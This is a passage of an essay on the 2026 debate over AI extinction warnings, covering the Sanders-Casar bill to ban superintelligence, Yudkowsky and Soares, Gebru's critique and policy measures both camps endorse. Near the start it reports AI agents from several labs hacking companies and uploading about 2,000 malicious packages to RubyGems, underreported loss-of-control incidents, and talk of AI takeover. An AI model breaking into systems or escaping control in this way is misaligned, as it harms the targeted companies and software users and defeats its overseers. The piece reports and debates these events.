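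Sam Altman's public statements also fit the hype claim poorly. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That November, when OpenAI was far richer, he said he didn't think people were going to go extinct and that "it's going to be great". If fear was selling his product, it is unclear why he would have stopped using it then. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI ethics researcher, suggested a more modest theory to Lovely: if companies have to be the villain, they would prefer the villainy to be "abstract and long-term in timeline". Lovely found this far more plausible than the idea that companies want people to expect death from their products. Raji's theory would explain why a company tolerates extinction talk, but not why it would start it.

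By September 2026, left-wing magazines were publishing opposing views on AI extinction warnings. Jacobin published both Richard Seymour's attack on AI doomsaying and Leigh Phillips's reply to people who call such alarm "criti-hype". In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) argues at length that companies can exaggerate a technology that is also dangerous.

*The Nation* treated the industry's warnings with suspicion in 2023. On 14 September 2026, it published an article by Futrelle. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can assume there are more. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one case. OpenAI then admitted that its agents had hacked a German wiki and reached RubyGems, which stores code used by programmers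 across the industry. Researchers said those agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

The cockroach argument works well for break-ins. California later alleged that OpenAI had told the public about only a third of its loss-of-control incidents, as Futrelle would have predicted. Getting from break-ins to extinction requires a much larger inference, for which he relies on the judgement of insiders. One is Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody knows how to measure progress towards a takeover, and the second half could be far harder than the first. But Cotra is a poor example of someone repeating an industry line. She had told Lovely that fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have", because companies building something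 that could kill everyone ought to face very strict laws.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to ruthless private companies having the power to shape the human future. Its argument doesn't depend on whether extinction is likely, because it holds that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe "whether or not" it ends in extinction. By the title's reasoning, executives who believe their warnings should stop building the technology, and those who don't are misleading the public. Dario Amodei usually answers that a less careful company would build it anyway. That may justify Anthropic's decision to continue while no law exists, but it also supports a law that stops everyone.

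Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian known for telling the rich at Davos to pay their taxes, changed sides. For years he agreed with critics who called AI a con, and he thought young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) now asks readers to compare the two sides' track records. He says the alarmed kept being right, though they sounded insane, while the reasonable-sounding sceptics kept being wrong. This is a good reason to trust the alarmed on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to trust them on extinction, where they cannot have a track record.

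### Warners who want to ban the product

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers can neither choose nor check what a modern AI ends up pursuing, because they train it until it performs well instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They argue that a superintelligence would probably pursue something people don't want, and would use the world's resources to get it. Engineers could not learn from this failure as they usually do, because it would kill them.

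Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop research on more powerful AI. They suggest banning anyone from keeping more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and making it illegal to publish research on more powerful methods. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to use military force to enforce a moratorium.

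The ban has support well beyond Berkeley. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. Bengio had already gone further, telling Lovely that efforts to build AI systems that could overpower people and have self-interest by design "should be criminalized".

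Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put the idea into a bill. Sanders had been working on the subject for months before Jacob Coxon's resignation made it front-page news. In April 2026 he brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol to discuss uncontrolled AI. On 10 August he wrote to the heads of three leading companies, including Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to pause. Obeidallah (2026), in *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity*, quotes the letter: "Stop building machines that humans cannot control."

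The two men unveiled the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, sets out its main provisions:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment
- a pause on the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
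- federal approval before any company deploys an advanced system
- penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases

The first half of that definition is a problem because an AI system can outdo the best people at one kind of work and still be worse than a competent employee at another. A court would have to decide whether such a system "exceeds human cognitive ability". The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. That month Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The original bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

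Several people who work for the companies endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or disastrously and said "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Far more of their colleagues preferred a milder measure that would not oblige anyone to slow down. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

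### Whether a call for a ban can serve the companies

The claim that extinction warnings are intended to serve large technology companies is wrong about Yudkowsky and Sanders. Both want to prohibit the models that investors expect AI companies to build next, and those models account for much of the companies' value. A company that spread fear to sell its product would not want it outlawed. Neither man has a model to sell, and Sanders has spent his career attacking large corporations.

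The argument could still be right about what the companies intend. An executive might encourage talk of extinction while expecting Congress never to pass a ban, which is a fairly safe assumption given the bill's poor chances. But he would also be giving evidence to people who want to imprison him, so a cautious executive would probably choose a less alarming way to advertise.

The effect reading doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky or Sanders want, and Yudkowsky's history supports it. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate the arrival of artificial general intelligence "than anyone else", and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Yudkowsky's writing may also have drawn engineers into the industry he opposes. Lovely thinks that many young engineers who read his blog absorbed his belief that such a machine would be the most important thing ever,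 and paid less attention to his belief that it would kill them.

A demand for a ban can also make smaller demands look moderate, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill appeared on the day technology executives urged the United Nations to act. Amodei's proposal for pacing and the voluntary accord that the companies signed six days later both look reasonable beside a ban with prison sentences. It is hard to say whether Sanders made the accord more likely. President Trump opposed strict rules in any case, and the bill might equally have frightened the companies into promising more than they otherwise would have.

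Even a ban that passed might benefit the companies it restrained. The United States has banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio since January 1971. Tobacco companies no longer had to outspend one another on commercials, and economists later found that the companies' shareholders had gained from the ban. A pause on larger models would similarly spare AI companies the enormous expense of racing to build them, while they kept selling their existing models. The gain might not last, though, because competitors a few months behind would reach the same limit and charge less, and the leaders would lose their only advantage.

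Investors' reaction to extinction warnings is also ambiguous because a company selling shares has to disclose the serious risks it knows about. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Appears to Be the First Company to Go Public by Warning*, presents Anthropic's share sale as the first in which a company argued that its own existence could cause humanity's downfall. But after years of public warnings, Anthropic could hardly have left this risk out of its disclosures, whether or not the warning impressed anyone.

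The responsibility claim fits advocates of a ban least well. Sanders addressed his letter to chief executives and told them to stop building, and people could go to prison under the bill. He has also responded to other harms, calling for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, months before he proposed to ban superintelligence.

### Turner, Piper and the list of real harms

Alex Turner and the journalist Kelsey Piper were among those who answered Gebru in September 2026. Turner, an AI safety researcher, had left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons. Military use is one of the present harms that critics accuse people like him of ignoring. His case shows that someone can spend years on the dangers of advanced AI and still give up a good job over a present harm. One resignation can't show what a whole community cares about, however, and Jack Clark of Anthropic admitted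 in 2022 that some people who work on long-term AI policy do "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate problems.

Piper objects that the list of "real" harms has shifted towards the ones that safety researchers warned about. There is some truth in this. In 2023, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna listed harms ranging from wrongful arrests to wage theft. By the autumn of 2026, even Karl Bode, who complained of doomsday panic, took AI-assisted bioweapons seriously, and Gebru was discussing at length how OpenAI's agents had come to break into another company. In 2023, a hacking spree by hundreds of cooperating agents would have sounded like one of the safety researchers' scenarios.

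But much of the list of harms has not changed. *Stochastic Parrots* discussed energy use in 2020, and data centres are now one of the most contested subjects in American local politics, which few safety researchers predicted. People who insist on evidence also ought to add a harm once it has happened. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman describes how climate deniers moved the goalposts, first saying that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't causing it, then that it wouldn't be so bad. The comparison is fair to a critic who said that agents could never do such things and now calls them an ordinary security problem, but not to one who only said that nobody had seen them yet.

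### The critics' answer

Bender and Hanna see doomers and boosters as two sides of one coin, so they think politicians who join coalitions against superintelligence have adopted Big Tech's own story. In their view, when Sanders asks what happens once a machine becomes "smarter than human beings", he accepts the companies' description of what they are making, and he gives it more credibility because he has nothing to sell.

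Big Tech may not have a single story about AI. On the day Sanders sent his letter, Meta's CEO, Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay that took the opposite position, promising a bright future and pushing back against talk of doom. Sanders accepts the extinction warning, as Altman and Amodei do, but draws a conclusion they reject. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a justification for the bill that resembles Gebru's criticism of the industry: "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules."

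Gebru argues that existing law is enough if governments enforce it. This is at least arguable for most of the harms she lists, but not for extinction, because liability makes a company pay after the harm, and after extinction there would be no claimants, courts or company. A judge can sometimes order a company to stop before harm occurs, but only if its conduct breaks a law, and no existing law forbids training an AI system that is too intelligent.

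This disagreement depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade can't leave the matter to lawsuits, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see a new federal department as expensive and flattering to the companies. The two could agree about corporate power and every fact of the Hugging Face attack and still vote differently on the bill.

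However, Gebru is closer to the advocates of a ban than this suggests. She says that anyone who builds a bridge needs permits, and the bill would similarly require approval before deployment. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, she and Émile Torres urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks and give up on artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky also wants companies to give it up, because he thinks they would succeed in building it and everyone would die, whereas Gebru thinks they are wasting resources and hurting people in pursuit of something nobody can properly specify or test.

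### Measures that both camps have endorsed

Whistleblower protection has the longest record of shared support. Gebru called for it in 2021, after losing her job at Google. Brown reports in *Ex-Google researcher* that Gebru was concerned that big companies fund much of AI research and can censor whatever makes them look bad. The employee group Google Walkout for Change made the same demand that year, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*. On the safety side, the think tank GovAI recommended it in a 2023 paper on regulating the most advanced models. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio endorsed an open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public.

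The two camps would not necessarily protect the same people. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations of the act or a danger of catastrophe. A law like that might have helped Coxon, but it would not have helped Gebru in 2020, because her dispute with Google was over a paper about energy use and bias.

Bengio and Hinton were also listed first on an October 2023 position paper that supports three more of the critics' demands. They wanted developers to be legally accountable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, to report incidents, and to let outsiders assess their models. Gebru, too, wants companies to be liable for what they build. She and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors called for mandatory disclosure in their reply to the pause letter, and Raji and several colleagues proposed a system of independent audits in 2022.

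Here too, the two camps agree more on wording than on details. *Stochastic Parrots* called for companies to disclose their training data, which would help an artist whose work a company had taken. Safety researchers mostly want to know about dangerous abilities and near misses. An auditor from the first camp would check whether a model rejects Black applicants for mortgages, while one from the second would check whether it can help make a virus. A law can require both. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and adds safety duties for the most powerful models.

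Autonomous weapons are another area of agreement. Joy Buolamwini supports the Stop Killer Robots campaign in her book *Unmasking AI*. The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons years before its pause letter. Bengio and Hinton signed the weapons letter alongside Yann LeCun and Noam Chomsky.

There is less agreement about which models the rules should cover. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Lovely that thresholds based on a model's size were a "massive carveout", because President Biden's executive order applied its reporting rules only to models that were probably larger than any yet trained. Markus Anderljung of GovAI wanted some rules for the most capable and widely used models already on the market, but he thought legislators would find it much easier to regulate systems that didn't exist yet. He may have been right about the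 politics, but critics fear that legislators will settle for laws on future systems because such laws require nothing of anyone now.

They disagree completely about what to do with a very powerful model that has hurt no one. Even if a company disclosed its training data, paid its data labellers well, passed an audit for discrimination and accepted full liability, Yudkowsky would still want the government to stop it from training the next model.
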